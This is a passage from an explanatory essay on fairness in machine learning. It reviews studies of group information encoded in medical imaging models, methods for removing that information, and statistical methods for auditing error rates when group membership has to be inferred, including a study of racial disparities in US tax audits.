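The best evidence for treating readable group information as a warning of unfairness comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained many versions of each diagnostic model with different settings, probed each version for group information, and measured how much more often it missed illness in one group than in another. These gaps were as large as 30 percentage points between age groups. Versions that encoded the group more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that rule out disease, 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung.

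Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode a group without using the information. A correlation across many models is still stronger evidence than a single successful probe. But their fairness gap measures violations of separation, and an optimal model for separable groups also violates separation when illness is more common in one group. A model closer to the optimal one could therefore both encode the group more strongly and have a larger gap.

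Some of their other results fit this explanation. Among the models that rule out disease, a smaller gap in missed illness between age groups went with a larger gap in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85. The groups also differ in how often they are ill. In the MIMIC chest X-rays that Glocker and colleagues studied, 38% of Black patients' scans and 29% of white patients' scans had no finding. When they resampled the test patients to correct for such differences, the disparities in error rates partly disappeared.

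### Testing whether predictions depend on the group

A more direct approach is to change how strongly a model encodes the group and see whether the gap changes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this for age in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained 125 models to detect fluid around the lungs, each with a second output that predicts the patient's age. They varied how errors in the age prediction affected the training of the backbone, pushing it either to encode age more strongly or to discard it.

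In the original data, models that encoded age more strongly were slightly less fair, with a rank correlation of 0.22. Brown and colleagues then dropped some patients from the training data so that those with the condition were on average 11 years older than those without it, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant correlation.

They also compared models that encoded age about equally strongly, as measured by a probe whose average error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the biased data, a difference that the probe's error could not have revealed.

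The same test can suggest that encoding is not the cause of a disparity. A model for skin conditions encoded age strongly and was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no systematic effect on this disparity, so the encoding probably did not cause it.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took 24 patient characteristics and, for each one, subtracted from the representation everything that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then retrained the final layer and measured the drop in diagnostic AUC, averaged over ten findings and six networks.

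| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Loss of diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to read from the representation, but the predictions depended on it most. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding, measured by the odds ratio, explained about half of the variation in the losses.

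Removing race also barely changed the gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. This result concerns only how a linear final layer uses race. After the removal, a nonlinear classifier could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more flexible final layer might have used them.

### Why removal cannot improve an ideal model

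Developers who worry about encoded group information often try to remove it. In adversarial training, they train a second network to predict the group from the representation, and train the main network to make that prediction fail. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the representation into two parts. One part goes to the final layer, and the other captures group information and is not used for prediction. Such methods usually aim at demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in every group.

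*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* proves that removing group information cannot be both effective and harmless if the model is used on people from the same distribution as its training data. The proof divides the features into those caused by the disease, X_D, and those caused by group membership, X_G. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_D might be the lesion and X_G the colour of the surrounding skin. Let Z be the representation that ordinary training produces, Z′ the representation after removal, and I mutual information.

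- Removal is effective if it eliminates group information that ordinary training would have encoded, so that I(A; Z) > I(A; Z′) = 0 in the training data.
- Removal is harmless if the new representation is as informative about the outcome as all the features together, so that I(Y; Z′) = I(Y; X_D, X_G) when the model is in use.

The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps the features that help to predict the outcome and discards the rest. Ordinary training then encodes X_G only if X_G helps to predict the outcome for people with the same X_D, so removal can be effective only in that case. After removal, the representation can depend only on X_D, so removal is harmless only if X_G does not help to predict the outcome when the model is in use. If the data have the same distribution in training and in use, these two conditions cannot both hold, and removal eliminates either nothing or something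 useful.

Real networks, such as DINOv2, often keep information they don't need. Eliminating group information from these networks can be harmless, which is an exception to the theorem. But this gives little reason to expect better predictions, since no representation contains more information about the outcome than the features do.

The paper's experiments agree with the theorem. The researchers applied adversarial removal to the eleven patient groupings that Jones and colleagues had used, with training and test data from the same source. For every grouping, accuracy fell or stayed about the same in both groups. Losses were largest where separability was lowest.

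### When the bias is absent in use

The same researchers then biased the training data but not the test data. They altered one group's images, dropped some of its patients to change how common the disease was, or changed some of its labels. Averaged over these three kinds of bias, the effect of removal on accuracy became more favorable as separability increased. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.56 for the group with the biased data and 0.60 for the other group. At low separability, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. At high separability, it improved accuracy for the group with the biased data and left the other group's accuracy about the same.

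This pattern makes sense because when the images reveal the group clearly, ordinary training can fully exploit the bias, so removal has more to correct. The researchers also suggest that strong group clues are easier to remove without affecting the disease features, while weak ones may be mixed with those features.

However, removal improved accuracy only when the researchers had altered the images. It helped little against differences in disease frequency or labelling, even for highly separable groups. As in the mislabelling experiment, all the most separable groupings come from large collections of chest X-rays, so separability may not be the only reason for the trend.

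### Two kinds of invariance

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, distinguish two goals developers may have when removing group information. Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group. Since the score depends only on the representation, this implies demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance requires the distribution to match across groups only among people with the same outcome, which implies separation.

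In the earlier example, a scan shows a finding and a harmless marker that reveals the group. If a developer deletes the marker, the representation contains only the finding. It is then class-conditionally invariant, because the disease looks the same in both groups. It is not marginally invariant, because 50% of group 1 is ill but only 10% of group 2, so 45% of group 1 and 17% of group 2 have the finding.

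To achieve demographic parity, a model that flags everyone with the finding would have to flag another 280 of every 1,000 people in group 2. These would come from the 830 without the finding, of whom only 20 are ill. If the model selected them at random, the false positive rate in group 2 would rise from 10% to 40%, while the rate in group 1 would stay at 10%. The model would also need the marker to select them. To make the groups look alike in the representation, it would have to treat people with the same scan differently because of their group.

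Parikh and colleagues use a known bound on the cost of demographic parity. Let π₀ and π₁ be the two groups' base rates and e₀ and e₁ their error rates. Then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Suppose the model flags the same share r of each group. In group a, r differs from the base rate π_a by the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least |r − π_a|. Adding the two groups' lower limits gives the bound.

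In the example, the error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points, even if the features reveal the disease perfectly. Flagging everyone with the finding gives error rates of 15% in group 1 and 11% in group 2. Flagging the additional people as well raises the rate in group 2 to 38%.

### Results on census records and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on the UCI Adult census records, where the task is to predict high income. They first removed half of the high earners from the group where high incomes were rarer, which widened the difference in base rates. The equalized-odds gap in the table measures how much true and false positive rates differ between the groups. The calibration gap compares how far each group's average score is from its outcome rate.

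| Training | AUC of the group probe | AUC for income | Gap in positive predictions | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Marginal invariance | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Marginal invariance made the shares of positive predictions nearly equal across groups, as intended, but it made income predictions much worse and widened the equalized-odds gap. Class-conditional invariance narrowed the gaps in both positive predictions and equalized odds, with a smaller loss of AUC. Both made calibration less equal. An auditor who judged the models by the probe alone would have preferred the one with the largest equalized-odds gap.

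The results on the other datasets were less uniform. Marginal invariance widened the equalized-odds gap in four of the seven prediction tasks, but narrowed it for COMPAS and for two diagnoses from chest X-rays. In the X-ray tasks, it halved or nearly halved the gap while lowering AUC by only 0.01. Class-conditional invariance narrowed the gap in six of the seven tasks and never lowered AUC by more than 0.03.

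No method removed all the group information. In the X-ray tasks, probes still predicted sex with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits from removal because it was incomplete and acted as a mild restraint on the model.

Askari and Golnari's results also show a benefit from incomplete removal. They erased the age, sex and race information that a linear model could read from chest X-ray representations. Before erasure, the model using the BiomedCLIP network wrongly cleared ill patients at a rate 16.7 percentage points higher for those under 40 than for those in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points and lowered the AUC by about 0.02. With the RAD-DINO network, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points, and a nonlinear probe could still predict sex almost perfectly.

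Erasure did not help all patients. Before erasure, BiomedCLIP missed illness less often in patients aged 80 and over than in the largest age group, but after erasure it missed illness more often in the older group.

Class-conditional invariance has another drawback when a disease tends to be more severe in one group. It requires ill people in both groups to have the same distribution of representations, so the model has to represent different severities in the same way. A doctor relying on the score could then no longer tell that some patients were sicker.

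### Whether the link will persist

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* identifies conditions under which removing group information helps, while Parikh and colleagues conclude that invariance is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. We can resolve most of this disagreement by asking whether the link between group and outcome in the training data will persist when the model is in use. In the census experiment, the test data had the same difference in base rates as the training data, so group information remained useful. In the experiments where removal helped, the researchers had created the link themselves, and the test data did not contain it.

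A hospital can ask whether the links between group and disease in its own data are likely to last. Heart disease will presumably remain more common in older patients, so a model that ignores age will make avoidable mistakes. But if patients from one region are scanned later because of a referral policy, the link between region and how the disease looks on a scan may vanish when the policy changes. Removing information about region from the model might then help, provided the scans reveal the region clearly.

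A test of whether removing group information harms a model has to use true outcomes. If doctors continue to overlook illness in one group, every new batch of records will show the same link between that group and recorded health, and a test on those records will make removal look harmful. A persistent link can also be unjust. Jones and Glocker argue that an expert has to decide which causal paths from group to outcome a model should preserve. On their account, the fairest model is the one that would perform best in a population without the unfair paths, even if no such population exists yet.

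When a model is used at another hospital, its developers may not know which links will persist. Yang and colleagues took models trained on the MIMIC chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer as reliably. For fluid around the lungs, the age gap in Boston and the age gap elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung and groups defined by sex and race together, the correlation was −0.50. Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three more had only a weakly positive one.

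Yang and colleagues then compared ways of choosing a model using only the Boston data, across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and grouping. They considered only models with a satisfactory overall AUC. Choosing the model that encoded the group least led to smaller average gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal had the smallest average gaps. This is good evidence that weak encoding helps when links are likely to change, at least if the aim is equal error rates.

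In theory, class-conditional invariance should work better in this situation. Parikh and colleagues prove that it still holds when a disease becomes more or less common in each group, as long as the disease looks the same, whereas marginal invariance does not. When they trained models on data with equal base rates and then made the rates unequal, the gap in positive predictions under marginal invariance grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized-odds gap under class-conditional invariance went from 0.05 to 0.03. Yet the method that did best in Yang and colleagues' comparison aims at marginal invariance. This may be because it did not remove all the group information, or because the disease did not look the same at every hospital.

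A probe at the original hospital is a poor substitute for an audit at the new one. One of Yang and colleagues' models, trained at Stanford to rule out disease, wrongly cleared ill men and ill women about equally often there. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

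## Audits that infer group membership from features

Many auditors do not know who belongs to which group. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that US rules have barred lenders from recording applicants' race for credit cards, car loans and student loans, and that health insurers lack this information for most of their members. Auditors then have to estimate each person's group from other features. The conclusions they can support depend on how well those features separate the groups.

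The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from surname and address. It uses Bayes' rule to combine census data on how common a surname is in each racial group and where members of each group live, assuming that surname and location are independent within each group. The US consumer finance regulator used BISG to support a case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million.

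### Two ways to estimate a group's error rate

Suppose there are two groups, a and b. Let p be the posterior for group a given the features that the auditor uses, and let m be 1 if the model makes an error about a person and 0 if it does not. (The same reasoning applies if m records a decision, such as approving a loan.) Auditors commonly use one of two estimators:

- Assignment places each person in the group whose posterior exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and leaves out anyone who reaches the threshold for neither group.
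- Weighting counts everyone in both groups, with weight p in group a and weight 1 − p in group b.

The weighted estimate of group a's error rate is E[pm]/P(A=a), and the true rate is E[1{A=a} × m]/P(A=a). Among people with the same features, the average of 1{A=a} × m equals p times the average of m, plus the covariance of group membership and error. The weighted estimate leaves out this covariance, so

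bias = −E[Cov(1{A=a}, m | features)] / P(A=a)

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derive this formula and propose the weighted estimator as an alternative to assignment. If m_a and m_b are the error rates of the two groups among people with the same features, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m_a − m_b). Hence

bias = −E[p(1 − p)(m_a − m_b)] / P(A=a)

The bias goes to zero as p(1 − p) does, however much the model's error rates differ between the two groups. It is also zero if people with the same features have the same error rate in both groups.

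Apart from its sign, the bias of the weighted estimate is the statistic T_a from controlled evaluation, with the auditor's features as the control variable. T_a is near zero for separable groups, which makes it a weak test for them but also makes the weighted estimate accurate. The limit on T_a also applies to the bias, which can still be large for a small group.

### Why assignment can exaggerate a gap

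Assignment has another source of bias, which Chen and colleagues illustrate with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poor one has the reverse. An auditor who assigns people by neighbourhood therefore counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as group a and everyone in the poor one as group b.

Suppose a lender approves every applicant from the rich neighbourhood and none from the poor one. It then approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b, but the auditor finds rates of 100% and 0%. In a second example, the lender favours group b within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of group b and 70% of group a in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of group b and 20% of group a in the poor one. The table shows group a's approval rate minus group b's, in percentage points, for each example. The weighted estimates follow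 from the formula and are not in the paper.

| Lending policy | True gap | Gap by assignment | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours group b within each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18 |

Assignment goes wrong in both examples because the people it misplaces are not typical of their group. It counts the 30 members of group b in the rich neighbourhood, who have high approval rates, as members of group a, and it makes the opposite mistake in the poor neighbourhood. Weighting corrects for differences between neighbourhoods but not within them. If the lender had favoured group a within each neighbourhood, weighting would have underestimated the gap.

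Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. They inferred race only from the racial composition of each applicant's census tract. Assignment exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The exaggeration arose mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group predominated, and assignment mostly counted applicants from those tracts.

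Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of applicants the auditor left out from 6.5% to 63%. But a low threshold is not a dependable remedy, because its smaller bias came from two opposing errors that happened to offset each other in these data.

### The range of error rates that fit the data

Kallus and colleagues ask what an auditor can conclude without assuming anything about how group and error are related among people with the same features. They prove that even unlimited data cannot determine the gap between two groups if the features leave both the group and the outcome uncertain for some share of people. Different gaps would fit the same data equally well, so the researchers calculate the exact range of gaps that the data allow.

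Suppose a model errs on 20 of 100 people who have the same features, and 90 of the 100 belong to group a. The other 10 people can account for at most 10 of the errors, so the model errs on 10 to 20 members of group a. Their error rate is therefore between 11.1% and 22.2%. The next table gives the ranges for other mixtures.

| Share of these people in group a | Error rate in group a | Error rate in group b |
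|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% to 28.6% | 0% to 66.7% |
| 90% | 11.1% to 22.2% | 0% to 100% |
| 99% | 19.2% to 20.2% | 0% to 100% |

When group a's share is very high, the auditor learns almost exactly how well the model performs on group a but nothing about its performance on group b. If 99 of 100 people are in group a and the model makes 20 errors, the one member of group b could be among the errors or the 80 correct predictions.

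In general, let e be the error rate among people with the same features. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues then imply that

width of the range for group a = E[min(p, 1 − p, e, 1 − e)] / P(A=a)

The width is at most the error rate of the best group classifier divided by the group's share of the population. A classifier identified gender in the Hebrew recordings 99.9% of the time, so the width would be at most 0.2 percentage points if half of the speakers were women. For sex in the MIMIC chest X-rays, the limit is about 12 percentage points under the normal model.

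A highly accurate group classifier can still be inadequate for auditing a model's error rate on a small group. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 people belong to group b and the rest to group a. Distinctive features pick out a set of 500 people, 450 of whom belong to group b. The other 550 members of group b are among the remaining 99,500 people. An auditor who guesses everyone's group from these features is right 99.4% of the time. If the model errs on 20% of the people in each set, its error rate could be anywhere from 19.5% to 20.2% for group a, but from 5% to 65% for group b. The weighted estimate is 20% for both groups and doesn't show how uncertain the rate for group b is.

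This uncertainty adds to ordinary sampling error. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) develops confidence bounds for auditing many groups at once when group membership is known, and even these bounds are wide for small groups. Testing more members of the group reduces sampling error, but the range from 5% to 65% would remain.

For true positive rates, the auditor also has to allow for uncertainty about how many people with the outcome belong to each group. Kallus and colleagues extend their bounds to this case. The ranges were narrow when they inferred race from genetic data in a study of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, but quite wide when they inferred race from location and income in mortgage lending.

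An auditor can narrow the range by adding assumptions. If error is independent of group given the features, the weighted estimate is exactly right, but Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic when the auditor has only a few features, such as surname and location.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, but a weaker assumption made it possible to estimate racial disparities in its audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. It estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. This probability was at most 10% for 77% of taxpayers and at least 90% for 4.4%, so the groups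 were far from perfectly separable.

The bounds of Kallus and colleagues were too wide to show whether Black taxpayers were audited more or less often than other taxpayers. One reason is that the IRS audits only about one return in 200. Among taxpayers with similar names and addresses, either group could account for all the audits if it made up more than about 0.5% of those taxpayers.

Elzayn and colleagues therefore compared two estimates of the gap. One was the weighted estimate. The other was the slope of a linear regression of audits on the predicted probability of being Black, which extrapolates from a probability of 0 to a probability of 1. If the predicted probabilities are correct, the true gap lies between the two estimates when both of these conditions hold:

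- Among taxpayers with the same predicted probability, Black taxpayers face more audits on average. The weighted estimate is then too low.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher predicted probability face more audits on average. The linear estimate is then too high.

If both relationships are reversed, the two estimates swap roles as upper and lower limits. If only one is reversed, the true gap may lie outside them.

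To test the conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter registrations that recorded race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole, and the researchers found similar results in six other states.

| Taxpayers | Weighted estimate of the gap | Linear estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| Claiming the EITC | 1.95 points | 2.89 points |
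| Not claiming the EITC | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a benefit for workers with low and middle incomes. The gaps are large compared with the overall audit rate of 0.54%, and they imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range is less certain for people who did not claim the credit, because the evidence for the second condition was inconclusive. In North Carolina, the true gap for this group was slightly larger than the linear estimate.

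Separability determines how far apart the two estimates are. If b is the predicted probability of being Black and b̄ is its average, a little algebra gives

weighted estimate / linear estimate = Var(b) / (b̄(1 − b̄)) = 1 − E[b(1 − b)] / (b̄(1 − b̄))

For taxpayers as a whole, the ratio is 0.60. If names and addresses determined race, b would always be 0 or 1, the ratio would be 1, and the two estimates would agree.

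A gap in audit rates is not enough to identify its cause. Elzayn and colleagues found that, among people who claimed the credit, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others who had underreported similar amounts of tax. In simulations, the gap among these claimants reversed when audits were chosen to find the most underreported tax, but kept its direction when they were chosen to find excessive claims for tax credits. The researchers therefore attribute much of the gap to the IRS's decision to prioritise those claims.

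### When the group predictor makes mistakes

All these methods need correct probabilities of group membership, and a predictor can be accurate on average but wrong for part of the population. In North Carolina, the predicted probabilities were roughly right overall but seemed somewhat too low for people who claimed the credit. Correcting them with the voter records barely changed the estimated gaps. Without such records, an auditor would not have known whether a correction mattered.

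A badly calibrated group predictor can bias an audit even when the groups are perfectly separable. Suppose the features determine everyone's group, but the predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to each person's true group and 0.1 to the other. If the groups are equally large and their true error rates are 10% and 30%, the probability-weighted estimates are 12% and 28%, so the gap appears to be 16 points instead of 20.

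Even correct posteriors can mislead an auditor who infers group membership from the same features the model uses. When groups are separable, the model tends to apply the wrong rule to people whose features look like the other group's, and the auditor tends to place these same people in the wrong group.

Suppose groups a and b have 1,000 members each, and 100 members of group b have features indistinguishable from those of group a. The model errs on 10% of group a, 10% of the other 900 members of group b, and all 100 of the indistinguishable members. Its true error rates are 10% for group a and 19% for group b. Assigning each person to the more likely group places those 100 members in group a, which gives error rates of 18% for group a and 10% for group b. Weighting each person by the correct posterior probabilities of membership gives 18% and 11%. Both methods make group a appear worse served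 when group b is, even though the auditor identifies 95% of people correctly.

Using the model's own features has one advantage. A group-blind model makes the same decision about everyone with the same features, so if the auditor's features include all of the model's inputs, the weighted estimate of how often the model flags each group is unbiased. Chen and colleagues point this out for decisions such as loan approvals. Estimates of error rates can still be biased, because people with the same features and the same decision can have different outcomes.

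An auditor who infers group membership from features other than the model's inputs, such as names and addresses, may assign the wrong group to people other than those the model misjudges. The separability of the model's inputs then does not indicate how good the audit is. A chest X-ray model may receive images that reveal race almost perfectly, while an auditor who has only surnames and addresses cannot infer the race of many of the same patients. Conversely, names may reveal more about bank customers' ethnicity than the financial records that the bank's model uses.

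The most direct remedy is to obtain true group labels for at least a sample of people, as the tax researchers did. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, allows providers and deployers of AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not suffice, and they must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that a US federal rule effective from 21 July 2026 removes liability for disparate impact (the unequal effects of a neutral policy) from the regulation on equal credit opportunity. This gives lenders one less legal reason to audit their models, but does not forbid them to do so.
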